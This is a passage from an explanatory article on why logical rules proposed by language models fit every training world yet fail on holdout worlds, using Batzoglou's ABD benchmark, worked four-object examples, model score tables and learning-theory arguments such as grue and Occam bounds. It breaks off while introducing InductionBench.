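# Why rules proposed by language models can fit every example and fail on new ones

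## Rules, examples and fresh cases

Rule discovery is the search for a general statement that accounts for a set of particular cases. A doctor does this when trying to find out what several patients with the same rash have all eaten. Researchers now give this task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads the cases and writes a rule, which can fit every case it read and still fail on the next case of the same kind. In *ABD* (2026), Serafim Batzoglou measured this failure with exact logical checks and called it validity brittleness.

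A rule, or hypothesis, may be written as an English sentence, a computer program or a formula of logic, and the choice affects how it can be checked. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of work on language models and rules, gives the example "Sam is a dragon". An English reader infers that Sam is dangerous, while a Chinese reader infers that Sam brings good fortune and a plentiful harvest. With a formula, once somebody has specified what its symbols stand for in a case, a program can compute whether it holds there, and everyone who runs the program gets the same answer. However, a formula leaves out most of what people know about dragons.

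### How a model proposes a rule

A researcher gives a language model a prompt containing a set of cases, a description of the task and a request for one general rule that covers every case. The model replies with a rule, and a separate program tests it on each case. In Batzoglou's problems, the reply is a single line containing a formula and a one-sentence description in plain English, and the program tests only the formula. The model gets one attempt and no feedback.

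The cases in the prompt are *training cases*. Cases of the same kind that the researcher keeps out of the prompt, and uses only after the model has given its rule, are *holdout cases*. The word "training" needs a warning. In machine learning it usually means the long process in which engineers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, on enormous amounts of data. Nothing of the sort happens here. The weights stay as they were, and the model reads the training cases in the prompt as it would read any other text. (Batzoglou avoids the ambiguity by writing "prompt worlds".)

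### Induction and abduction

In this field, induction means inferring a rule for labels from labelled examples. In He and Chen's example, an observer sees ninety-nine swans, labels each one "white", concludes that all swans are white, and then meets a black swan. The ninety-nine swans are training cases and the black swan is a holdout case. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into an exact task. The model gets several small collections of objects, each object labelled yes or no, and must write one formula that is true of exactly the yes objects in every collection.

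Abduction starts from a surprising observation and looks for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes someone who enters the kitchen one morning and finds a plate, a cup, breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton on the table. A housemate probably had a midnight snack. A burglar could also have eaten there, but that explanation is more contrived.

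Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", gave this reasoning a pattern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out. We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. The conclusion is only a suspicion, because it does not follow from the evidence as a theorem follows from axioms. Similarly, "all swans are white" does not follow from ninety-nine white swans.

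Writers use "induction" and "abduction" in different ways. Peirce used "abduction" for forming hypotheses, while most philosophers today use it for justifying them. He and Chen, who follow Peirce, reserve "induction" for the later stage of testing a hypothesis against new observations. Here, both words refer to ways of arriving at a rule, with induction starting from labels and abduction from an event that contradicts expectations.

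### Defaults and exceptions

What ought to happen is often just what normally happens. A statement that normally holds but allows exceptions, such as "birds fly", is a *default*. Anyone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, then take the conclusion back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), an entry on logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn.

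In ordinary logic, a single penguin makes "all birds fly" false, so logicians write the exceptions into the statement. TU Dresden's lecture slides *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) give the usual version, "all birds that are not abnormal fly", where "abnormal" means only "exempt from this default".

The device can be abused, because if someone declares every bird abnormal, no evidence can count against the default. The usual safeguard is to assume as few abnormal cases as possible. The computer scientist John McCarthy based most of the applications in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986) on this idea.

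Batzoglou's *ABD* problems combine defaults with abduction. The model gets a default and some facts that conflict with it, and must explain the conflict by working out which objects are exempt. It must write an *exception rule*, a single formula that picks out the exempt objects in every case by their properties and relations rather than listing them by name.

### Reading a world of four objects

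Each case in these problems is a *world*, a small collection of objects with a full list of their properties and relations. Here is one with four objects.

- Objects: a, b, c, d
- P: b, d
- Q: a, d
- R: (a, b), (c, a), (c, d), (d, a)
- S: (c, a), (c, b)

P and Q are properties, which an object has or lacks. R and S are relations, which run from one object to another. The pair (a, b) in the list for R can be pictured as an arrow labeled R from a to b. Direction matters, and there is no R-arrow from b to a. Anything not listed is false, so c does not have P, and b has no outgoing arrows. The letters stand for nothing in particular, so knowledge about birds or dragons does not help.

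Formulas about such a world rely on two phrases, "there is" (the symbol is ∃) and "for all" (the symbol is ∀). Logicians call them quantifiers. In the formulas below, x is the object under discussion and y is any object in the world, x included. Take first

∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y))

The sign ∧ means "and", so the formula is true of x when there is a y such that x has an R-arrow to y and y has P. It is true of a, because a has an R-arrow to b and b has P. It is also true of c, which has R-arrows to a and d. Although a lacks P, d has it, and one suitable y is enough. The formula is false of d, whose only R-arrow goes to a, and of b, which has no R-arrow to anything.

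The other quantifier is stricter:

∀y (R(x, y) → P(y))

The arrow sign in the middle means "if … then", so the formula reads "for all y, if x has an R-arrow to y, then y has P". In other words, every R-arrow from x leads to an object with P. A single R-arrow from x to an object without P makes the formula false. It is false of c, because of the arrow from c to a, and false of d for the same reason. It is true of a. It is also true of b, which has no R-arrows and therefore none that leads to an object without P.

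Because the world is finite, a program can check any such formula by going through the objects one at a time. With four objects, "there is a y" becomes four statements joined by "or", and "for all y" becomes four joined by "and". Batzoglou's worlds have nine to twelve objects, and a typical problem includes six to nine worlds in the prompt. Checking these by hand would be tedious, but the logic solver Z3 does it easily.

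### One rule that repairs a default and one that does not

Suppose the default is that any object with an R-arrow to an object with P has Q, unless it is exempt. With Ab(x), short for "abnormal", to mean that x is exempt, and ¬ to mean "not", the default is

∀x (∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Q(x))

This has the same form as the sentence about birds, with "has an R-arrow to an object with P" in place of "is a bird" and "has Q" in place of "flies".

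With no exceptions, the default applies to a and c, the two objects that satisfy the "there is" formula. The default holds for a, which has Q, but fails for c, which does not, just as "birds fly" fails for penguins. An exception rule is *valid* in a world if the default, with the exceptions that the rule names, holds there without contradiction. A rule is therefore valid in this world if and only if it marks c.

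The prompts printed in *ABD* (2026) forbid two shortcuts that would make the task too easy. The rule may not name objects, so "x is c" is not allowed. It also may not mention the property or relation in the default's conclusion, here Q. Otherwise the model could always answer that the exceptions are the objects without Q, which accounts for every failure of the default only by restating it.

A rule that stays within these limits is

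∃z S(x, z)

or, in the notation that the model has to use, `(exists z (S x z))`. An object is exempt if it has an S-arrow to something. In this world only c has one. The rule marks c, the default no longer applies to c, and it holds for a as before. The rule is valid. It also marks one object, and no valid rule could mark fewer.

Used as an exception rule, the "for all" formula exempts an object if every R-arrow from it leads to an object with P. It exempts a and b, neither of which needed an exemption, and misses c.

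| Object | Does the default apply? | Has Q? | Exempt if it has an S-arrow | Exempt if all its R-arrows lead to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | no | yes |
| c | yes | no | **yes** | **no** |
| d | no | yes | no | no |

The row for c is decisive. The second rule has twice as many exemptions as the first but the same faulty default.

A formula that is true of every object would also be valid, in this world and any other, but it would exempt every object and leave the default with no content. Batzoglou's prompts therefore put validity first, then exempting as few objects as possible, and favor the shorter rule when rules tie on both. The S-arrow rule does well on all three criteria.

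### The next world

Here is a second world that the model was not shown. It uses the same four names, but its a is unrelated to the a in the first world.

- Objects: a, b, c, d
- P: a
- Q: c, d
- R: (b, a), (c, a), (d, b)
- S: (a, d), (c, d)

The default is unchanged and applies to b and c, which both have an R-arrow to a, the only object with P. c has Q but b does not, so b needs an exemption. The S-arrow rule exempts a and c, neither of which needs it. It does not exempt b, which has no S-arrow, so the default fails at b and the rule that worked in the first world is invalid in the second.

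More training cases would not necessarily have exposed the flaw in this rule. In the two worlds Batzoglou uses to illustrate the task, the object that breaks the default happens to have an S-arrow, so the rule repairs both. More worlds like these would have fit the rule too, making it look better supported.

The checking program correctly found the rule valid in the first world and invalid in the second. S does not occur in the default, so the next offending object did not need to have an S-arrow just because the last one did. But anyone who saw only the first world would have seen a short rule that passed an exact test with the fewest possible exceptions. The puzzle is how a rule can pass such a test and fail the next one, and whether anything in the rule or the training cases could have revealed the problem beforehand.

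## Validity brittleness defined and measured

One failure in a pair of hand-made worlds is weak evidence. Batzoglou ran the same experiment on 600 problems, with rules written by language models, using *ABD*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring method). The worlds in 195 of these problems are fully observed, which means that the prompt determines every fact, as in the examples so far. The other 405 problems leave some facts unknown, which changes what counts as a valid rule. The definitions below are for fully observed worlds.

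### The default and the rule

Every problem has one default of the form

∀x (φ(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ψ(x))

Here φ is the condition under which the default applies and ψ is its conclusion. The fully observed problems use five defaults, and T1 is the one from the previous section.

| Default | Condition φ: x has | Conclusion ψ: x has | Symbols the rule may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | an R-arrow to an object with P | Q | P, R, S |
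| T2 | an R-arrow to an object with P | an S-arrow to an object with Q | P, R |
| T3 | an S-arrow to an object with P | an R-arrow to an object with Q | P, S |
| T4 | an R-arrow to an object with P | an S-arrow to an object whose R-arrows all lead to P | P, Q, R |
| T5 | an R-arrow to an object with P | no S-arrow to an object without Q | P, R, S |

The model answers with a formula α(x), and the checking program substitutes it for Ab(x) in every world of the problem. If the model could give a separate formula for each world, it could list the objects that break the default there without finding a pattern.

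The last column follows from the ban on rules that merely restate the default's failure. In general form, such a rule would be

α(x) = φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(x)

A rule that simply restated the conclusion would get a perfect score on both training and holdout worlds without explaining anything. Batzoglou prevents this by barring rules from using enough of the conclusion's symbols. In T4, barring S is enough, so rules can still use P and R even though they also appear in the conclusion. In T2, the model must identify which objects lack a suitable S-arrow using only P and R.

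### Validity, cost and gap

In symbols, a rule α is valid in a world W if

W ⊨ ∀x (φ(x) ∧ ¬α(x) → ψ(x))

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the world on the left. An object is an offender if the default applies to it but the conclusion is false of it. A rule is valid in W exactly when it marks every offender in W, whether or not it also marks other objects.

It does add to the cost, which is the number of objects that the rule marks:

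cost(α, W) = |{a in W : α(a) is true in W}|

For comparison, the solver Z3 finds the lowest cost that any set of exemptions could have. It ignores formulas and picks the exempt objects freely:

OptCost(W) = the size of the smallest set A such that the default holds in W when exactly the objects in A are exempt

In a fully observed world this is just the number of offenders, because each of them needs an exemption and nothing else does. The gap is the difference between the two costs, averaged over the k worlds of a problem:

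Gap(α) = (1/k) × Σ [cost(α, Wᵢ) − OptCost(Wᵢ)]

For a valid rule, the gap is therefore the average number of needless exemptions per world. The gap is undefined for invalid rules. In the first world of the previous section, the S-arrow rule has a gap of 0, and a rule that exempts all four objects has a gap of 3.

A gap above zero does not prove that a better rule exists. Z3 can choose a different set of objects in each world, while the model has to use one formula, written in a restricted vocabulary, to pick out the objects in every world. Batzoglou therefore calls the gap an overestimate of how far a rule is from the best one.

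A model can always answer with the default's own condition, α = φ, since the necessary symbols are always available, as the table shows. This rule marks every object to which the default applies, including every offender, so it is valid in every fully observed world, even those not yet generated. Like a rule that exempts every object, it leaves the default with nothing to apply to. Any rule with a lower cost in some world must leave out at least one object there to which the default applies, and it stays valid only as long as none of the objects it leaves out is an offender.

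### How the training worlds are made

For each problem, Batzoglou's generator first picks a planted rule from a library of templates, using only those that fit the symbols allowed for the default. The templates range from ones with no quantifiers to ones with several nested quantifiers.

It then draws worlds at random. In the *ABD* preprint, a fully observed world has nine to eleven objects. Between 20% and 60% of them have P, and the same range applies to Q. R-arrows connect 12% to 25% of the ordered pairs of objects, and S-arrows connect 8% to 18%. A world of ten objects therefore has 12 to 25 R-arrows.

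A filter discards most of the unsuitable draws. The planted rule must be valid in the world, and its cost may exceed the lowest possible cost by at most one. Each world must have at least one offender, and offenders may make up at most a fifth of the objects, so a world of nine to eleven objects has one or two. The generator also checks the worlds of a problem together and rejects sets whose total costs are so low that the problem would be too easy.

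In these random draws, the filter is the main link between the offenders and the symbols a rule may use. In a T2 problem, for example, P and R would not indicate which objects lack an S-arrow to an object with Q without the filter. If a model finds some other regularity in the training worlds, unrelated to the planted rule, it is probably a coincidence.

Batzoglou tries to remove the coincidences most likely to mislead a model before any model sees the problem. The generator assembles a pool of competitors, which are rules that a solver might propose with little effort. They include simple formulas with at most one quantifier, shortcuts that models used in earlier runs, and small variations on the planted rule. According to the preprint, the pool holds at most 30 competitors per problem. A competitor survives if it is valid in every training world so far and its total number of exemptions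 is close to the planted rule's, typically within two. While any competitors survive, the generator looks for another world that makes at least one of them invalid or in need of many more exemptions, and adds it to the training worlds. It accepts the problem when no competitor survives and rejects it if the number of worlds reaches a limit first.

The S-arrow rule from the previous section would belong in this pool. If it fit the first few worlds of a T1 problem, the generator would add a world like the second one in that section, and a model that checked its answer would detect the failure. After this hardening, the fully observed problems have nine training worlds on average.

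However, hardening works only against the 30 rules in the pool, and a model can write a formula that is not among them. Hardening also does not target high-cost rules. The rule α = φ can never become invalid, so the generator counts it as beaten once its cost is high enough.

The planted rule is a reference point, and models sometimes find a rule with fewer exceptions. GPT-5.4 did so in 56.8% of its valid answers across the fully observed problems and one of the two kinds of problem with unknown facts.

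### What the holdout worlds measure

Each problem has five holdout worlds. The generator draws them with the same settings as the training worlds and applies the same checks, but it does not harden them against competitors. The planted rule is valid in all five, so every problem has at least one solution that works in every training and holdout world with no more than one needless exemption in each. A model's failure therefore cannot be explained by a pattern that stopped holding.

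Batzoglou describes this test in two incompatible ways. An appendix to the preprint of *ABD* calls it "a pure i.i.d. distributional test". Cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when they come from the same source in the same way and don't influence each other. A researcher gets such a test by shuffling the cases and holding some out. But the preprint's main text and the version in the KR 2026 proceedings both state that the holdout is "not an i.i.d. split".

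The main text is right. Some training worlds were included because they defeat a particular competitor, and no holdout world had to do that. The preprint also describes a check that keeps the costs of each holdout world within the range found in the training worlds, so the two sets are not independent either. Their average costs are similar. In the preprint's figures for fully observed problems, the lowest possible cost averages 1.27 per training world and 1.33 per holdout world, and the planted rule's cost averages 1.78 and 1.88, respectively.

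The test measures whether a rule that passed a deliberately awkward set of cases also passes some ordinary ones. This should favor the models, because the holdout worlds are easier and a bad rule has fewer chances to fail on five worlds than on the nine used in training. The effect is visible in weak models such as GPT-4o, whose rules were valid on all training worlds in 9% of the fully observed problems and on all holdout worlds in 17%. Harder worlds therefore do not explain why a strong model's score falls from training to holdout.

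Besides poor rules, the drop may arise because training worlds chosen to defeat shortcuts are a little odd, and a rule could fit their oddities. A second holdout set, hardened in the same way as the training worlds, would show how much of the drop comes from this, but *ABD* does not have one.

### Brittle rules

With T for the training worlds of a problem and H for its holdout worlds, the definition is short:

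α is brittle if α is valid in every W in T and invalid in at least one W in H

Validity brittleness is the tendency to produce rules that fit every example but fail on new ones. Whether a rule counts as brittle depends on which worlds happen to be in the holdout set H. A single holdout failure shows that a rule does not hold in general, but passing five holdout worlds is only weak evidence that it does. A rule that fails in one out of ten new worlds has a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Batzoglou's count of brittle rules is therefore lower than the number that would eventually fail.

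The usual measure of this failure is conditional holdout validity. Among rules valid on all training worlds, it is the share that are also valid on all holdout worlds. GPT-5.4 scored 28.5% over all 600 problems, so more than two thirds of its rules that were valid on all training worlds were brittle.

### The rule that counted to one

The preprint of *ABD* works through a problem labeled ABD_FULL_TH7_021. The problem has ten training worlds, five holdout worlds and default T2, under which an object with an R-arrow to an object with P normally has an S-arrow to an object with Q. The rule may mention only P and R. Here, "P-neighbors of x" means the objects with P that x has an R-arrow to.

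Google's Gemini 3 exempted the objects with exactly one P-neighbor. In the notation of the previous section, its rule was equivalent to

∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y) ∧ ∀z (R(x, z) ∧ P(z) → z = y))

The first part requires that a P-neighbor y exists, and the "for all" part requires that any P-neighbor z is the same object as y. This rule was valid in all ten training worlds but failed in three of the five holdout worlds.

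Two worlds of four objects are enough to show how. This could be a training world:

- Objects: a, b, c, d
- P: b, d
- Q: a
- R: (a, b), (c, b), (c, d)
- S: (c, a)

The default applies to a and c, since b and d have no R-arrows. Object a has one P-neighbor, b, and no S-arrow, so it is an offender. Object c has two P-neighbors, b and d, but it is not an offender because it has an S-arrow to a, which has Q. The exactly-one rule marks only a, so it is valid, with a gap of 0.

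Now for a holdout world, which differs in a single arrow:

- Objects: a, b, c, d
- P: b, d
- Q: a
- R: (a, b), (c, b), (c, d)
- S: (c, b)

The S-arrow from c now leads to b, which does not have Q, so c is also an offender. But c still has two P-neighbors, so the rule still does not select it, and the default fails.

| World | Object | P-neighbors | S-arrow to an object with Q? | Needs an exemption? | Exempt if exactly one P-neighbor | Exempt if at least one P-neighbor |
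|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | a | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| training | c | 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| holdout | a | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| holdout | c | 2 | no | **yes** | **no** | yes |

A rule for T2 may use only the symbols P and R, whose lists are the same in both worlds, so every permitted rule marks the same objects in both. A rule with a perfect score in the training world marks only a, so it fails in the holdout world. To be valid in both, a rule must also mark c, which is a needless exemption in training.

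Batzoglou attributes the real failure to objects with two or more P-neighbors in three of the holdout worlds. That explanation is incomplete, because the rule fails only where such an object also lacks an S-arrow to an object with Q. In the toy training world, c has two P-neighbors and the rule is still valid.

For the same problem, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave a rule that passed all fifteen worlds. It exempts every object with at least one P-neighbor, as in the last column of the table. Batzoglou comments that the rule generalizes because it avoids accidental assumptions about the number of neighbors. The fuller reason is that "has at least one P-neighbor" is the condition of T2 itself. The rule is therefore α = φ, which cannot fail in any world and exempts every object the default applies to.

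There was little evidence in the ten training worlds for exempting only objects with exactly one P-neighbor. Opus's rule marked all 34 objects to which the default applied. Its gap was 2.20 per world, or 22 needless exemptions in all, which leaves 12 offenders. Gemini's rule marked 30 objects. The other four had two or more P-neighbors, and because the rule was valid, none of them was an offender. That was the only evidence for treating them differently from the other 30. If the 12 offenders had been scattered among the 34 objects at random, all four would have been non-offenders about one time in six.

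By the prompt's criteria, though, Gemini 3 gave the better answer on the training worlds, since both rules were valid there and 30 is less than 34. The models were told in the prompt that the evaluation would include holdout worlds, but its ranked criteria don't cover them. Of the eleven models Batzoglou tested on this problem, seven gave brittle rules and two gave rules that were also valid on the holdout worlds.

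### Eleven models on 600 problems

Batzoglou collected the answers between January and March 2026. Besides Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, the models were Google's Gemini 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Nous Research's Hermes 4. Each model attempted each problem once, without seeing any solved examples. Models with a thinking mode could use it for up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Batzoglou set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.1, so a second attempt would usually have produced much the same answer.

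Few answers failed for trivial reasons. The checking program added missing closing brackets to 1.3% of them and could not read another 3.4%. A further 21.7% were proper formulas that were invalid in at least one training world.

The table gives the results from the published version of *ABD*, sorted by gap. A rule counts as valid in training only if it is valid in every training world of its problem, and likewise for holdout. The column for brittle rules is the training score minus the holdout score. This is a minimum, because a few rules failed in training but passed in holdout, which raised the holdout score.

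| Model | Gap in training | Valid in training | Valid in holdout | Brittle, at least | Fully observed problems only: training / holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.04 | 19.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% | 9% / 17% |
| Hermes 4 | 2.80 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0% | 3% / 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.84 | 71.5% | 64.8% | 6.7% | 60% / 58% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.55 | 95.9% | 80.6% | 15.3% | 96% / 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.51 | 95.2% | 82.2% | 13.0% | 96% / 88% |
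| Gemini 3.1 | 1.30 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 28.3% | 99% / 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.25 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 30.7% | 85% / 54% |
| Gemini 3 | 1.23 | 76.9% | 49.6% | 27.3% | 77% / 60% |
| Grok 4 | 1.21 | 89.4% | 59.1% | 30.3% | 87% / 61% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 36.6% | 100% / 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 60.4% | 76% / 18% |

Judged on the training worlds alone, Opus 4.6 would be the best model here, with a valid rule for nearly every problem, but more than a third of its answers were brittle. Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly worse on those worlds and kept 82.2% on holdout. GPT-4o and Hermes 4 had hardly any brittle rules, but only because they rarely found a rule that fit the training worlds.

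Batzoglou advises readers to treat small differences among Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner as near-ties. This is sensible for Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner, whose holdout scores are 1.6 points apart. But the 20-point gap between Grok 4.1 Fast and Opus 4.6 is too large to count as a near-tie, because with 600 problems each score has a standard error of about two points.

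Going down the table, the gap shrinks and the share of brittle rules rises at almost every step. The models that exempted the fewest objects needlessly were the ones whose rules broke most often. The pattern also holds on the fully observed problems alone, where Kimi K2 Thinking had a gap of 1.45 and lost 2 points between training and holdout, while GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.13 and lost 58. Eleven models are too few to establish a law, and the models differ in other ways, including the length of their formulas. But the definitions would lead us to expect this pattern. To exempt fewer objects than the safe rule α = φ, a model has to leave some objects to which the default applies unexempted, and each distinction it uses to do so may turn out to be a coincidence, like the number of P-neighbors.

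This also means that holdout validity is a poor score to maximize and is informative only alongside the gap. A program that always copied the default's condition would score 100% on the fully observed problems, in both training and holdout, without looking at any of the worlds.

The preprint of *ABD* counts 357 brittle rules among all the models' answers to the fully observed problems. About a third of them, 121, were invalid in at least three of the five holdout worlds, as Gemini 3's exactly-one rule was.

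The scores in *ABD* are for models from early 2026. Its tables stop at GPT-5.4, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. A newer model could do much better without falling back on the safe rule, because the planted rules in the fully observed problems have an average gap of about half an exemption per world, and none of them is brittle.

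## Why fitting every example does not establish a rule

Every problem in *ABD* has at least one rule that is valid in all its training and holdout worlds, but a model cannot find it just by checking candidates against the training worlds. The argument for this has three premises, and it applies to people as much as to language models:

1. For any finite set of cases, many different rules fit all of them.
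2. Some of these rules disagree about new cases.
3. Fit cannot decide between the rules, because all of them fit.

Fitting every case is therefore not enough to establish any one of the rules.

### Four rules for one world

The first four-object world from the opening section shows this. Its default applies to a and c, and only c needs an exemption. Each rule in the table exempts only c in that world. In the next world, only b needs an exemption.

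| Exempt x if | First world: exempts | Next world: exempts | Valid in the next world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x has an S-arrow to something | c | a, c | no |
| x has R-arrows to two different objects | c | nothing | no |
| no R-arrow leads to x | c | c, d | no |
| x has an R-arrow to an object with P, and no S-arrow leads to x | c | b, c | **yes** |

All four rules are valid in the first world with a gap of 0, so only length separates them under Batzoglou's criteria. The shortest is the S-arrow rule, which fails in the next world. (The next section covers whether simpler rules generally last longer.) Fitting two worlds doesn't establish the last rule in the table either, because it will fail as soon as an S-arrow leads to an offender.

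The list is easy to extend. One way is to add a condition about the whole world, such as "and at least two objects have P". The condition is true in the first world, so adding it changes nothing there. In the next world only one object has P, so the condition is false and the rule exempts nothing.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about everyday observation by inventing the word "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of notes from the University of Notre Dame, defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose someone has looked at 1,000 emeralds and found every one green. All 1,000 are also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that the next emerald will be blue. Neither rule requires an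 emerald to change color, because they differ only about emeralds that nobody has observed.

Hardly anyone would bet on blue. People may be right to prefer "green" to "grue", but the 1,000 emeralds cannot be their reason, because the emeralds are the same whichever word describes them. One could object that the definition of "grue" mentions the time of observation, but Goodman shows that this depends on the language. He introduces a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention time.

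Batzoglou's formulas cannot express the original grue, because they cannot refer to when someone looked at a world or which worlds were in the prompt. But a formula can depend on something that happens to be true of the training worlds, as Gemini 3's rule about objects with exactly one P-neighbor did.

### The version space

Computer scientists call the set of rules that still fit the data the *version space*. If H is the set of rules under consideration and T is the set of training worlds, then

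VS(H, T) = {α in H : α is valid in every W in T}

Another training world can remove rules from the version space, the set of rules that fit every training example, but never add any. The rules in this set can still differ in their *error*, the share of future cases they get wrong. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, illustrates this with six imaginary rules. Two of them fit the training data perfectly, and their errors are 10% and 20%. Another rule gets 20% of the training cases wrong but has an error of only 10%, so it does better on future cases than the perfectly fitting rule with the 20% error.

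If H contains every possible rule, the version space does not help with new cases. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use this fact in one of the proofs in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). Suppose there are twelve possible cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to nine of them. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules, and 2³ = 8 of them fit the nine known answers, one for each way of filling in the other three. For any unseen case, four of these rules give yes and four give no, so either prediction would be wrong under half of the rules that fit the data.

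A learner can predict new cases only if it rules out some rules before seeing any cases. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, called this restriction "bias" and showed how to measure it. The stronger the bias, the fewer cases a learner needs. A learner with no such restriction could use a table that stores every training case with its answer and answers "no" to everything else. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, point out that such a table always fits the training cases, but that nobody would expect it to predict new ones.

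### How many cases would be enough

Once H is limited, we can calculate how many cases a learner needs. The standard result comes from *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer and the same colleagues, who gave a short proof of it in 1989. To apply the result to worlds, we call a rule bad if it is invalid in more than a fraction ε of the worlds the source can produce.

- A bad rule passes one random world with probability less than 1 − ε.
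- It passes m independent worlds with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
- The probability that at least one bad rule in H passes all m worlds is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules in H.

Setting this last quantity equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m cases has

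error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where ln is the natural logarithm.

With 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9. For nine worlds, the average for the fully observed problems, the bound is 1.1, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 99 worlds. Part of the looseness comes from replacing (1 − ε)ᵐ with e^(−εm), but without that step the bound for nine worlds is still 0.67, so a rule that fits all nine could still fail in two out of three new worlds. A language with nested quantifiers can also express far more than 1,000 rules. With a million, a bound of 0.1 takes about 168 worlds.

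The proof works for any list of rules, simple or complicated, as long as someone fixes the list before looking at the cases. This is one reason to be careful with the title of the 1987 paper. Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), objects to treating results of this kind as a proof of Occam's razor. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so a rule that passed nine worlds may still be excellent. The safe rule α = φ, for example, never fails in a fully observed world, but we know this from the form of the default, not from the nine worlds it passed.

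The bound does not strictly apply to *ABD*, because it multiplies the probabilities for m worlds, which is valid only if the worlds are drawn independently from the same source as future ones. Batzoglou's generator adds some training worlds because the earlier ones did not rule out a competing rule, so the later worlds depend on the earlier ones.

This need not hurt the learner, because well-chosen cases can rule out far more rules than random ones. The Brussels slides describe a learner that can ask about any case, as in twenty questions. If each answer rules out half of the remaining rules, ten answers can identify one rule among 1,000. Hardened worlds have some of this advantage, but only against the rules the generator targeted.

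### Picking a lucky rule

The bound gets worse as the number of candidates grows because some bad rules pass by luck, and a solver that keeps whatever passes will tend to pick them. As a made-up example, suppose a solver considers 20 candidate rules, each valid in 70% of worlds, and that the rules pass or fail independently. There are six training worlds, the average for one of the two kinds of *ABD* problem with unknown facts.

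- One particular rule passes all six worlds with probability 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.
- At least one of the 20 passes all six with probability 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)²⁰ ≈ 0.92.
- A rule that has passed all six then passes five new worlds with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

So the solver will almost certainly find a rule that fits the training worlds, but that rule will probably fail on new ones. Fitting the training worlds does not make it any better than the other 19 rules.

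A formula and a slight variation on it tend to pass or fail together, so real candidates are not independent. Twenty of them would behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the chance that at least one passes would be lower than 0.92. The 0.17 would stay the same. Using nine training worlds instead of six also lowers the chance that at least one rule passes, from 0.92 to 0.56.

Suppose one of the 20 candidate rules is valid in every world and the other 19 are as before. A solver who picks at random among the rules that pass all six training worlds will still choose the valid one only 39% of the time, because on average two of the others also pass.

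Batzoglou prompts the model to look for a pattern, verify it against all the worlds and give only the final answer. A reader therefore sees a single rule and cannot tell whether it was the first the model tried or the fiftieth, so they cannot judge how likely it is to fit the examples by luck.

### Small faults and strict scoring

Some brittle rules are nearly right. A rule that is valid in 87% of worlds passes all five holdout worlds with probability 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50, so it counts as a failure half the time. Similarly, GPT-5.4 would get its conditional holdout validity of 28.5% if every rule it found that fit the training worlds were valid in 78% of new ones, so that score does not mean that its rules fail in most new worlds.

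But the scoring cannot explain all of the failures, because many brittle rules fail in most of the holdout worlds. If every brittle rule had an 87% chance of holding in each world, only about 4% of them would fail in three or more of the five. In the fully observed problems, about a third did.

### Would more data solve the problem?

Part of the problem is that nine worlds are too few. The bound shows that bad rules become very unlikely to survive when there are enough independent worlds. However, the bound applies only to rules that a learner has already found, and a learner may have all the data it needs and still not find a rule that fits.

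Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, tested language models on problems where the data are sufficient in theory. The rules in these problems rewrite strings of letters. One example changes b to a whenever the two letters before it are "ba", so "bab" becomes "baa", and leaves everything else alone. What happens to a letter depends only on a window of k letters, in this case the letter itself and the two before it, so k = 3. (This is the simplest of the three types of rule in the benchmark. In the other two, the context comes from the output string, on the left or on the right.)

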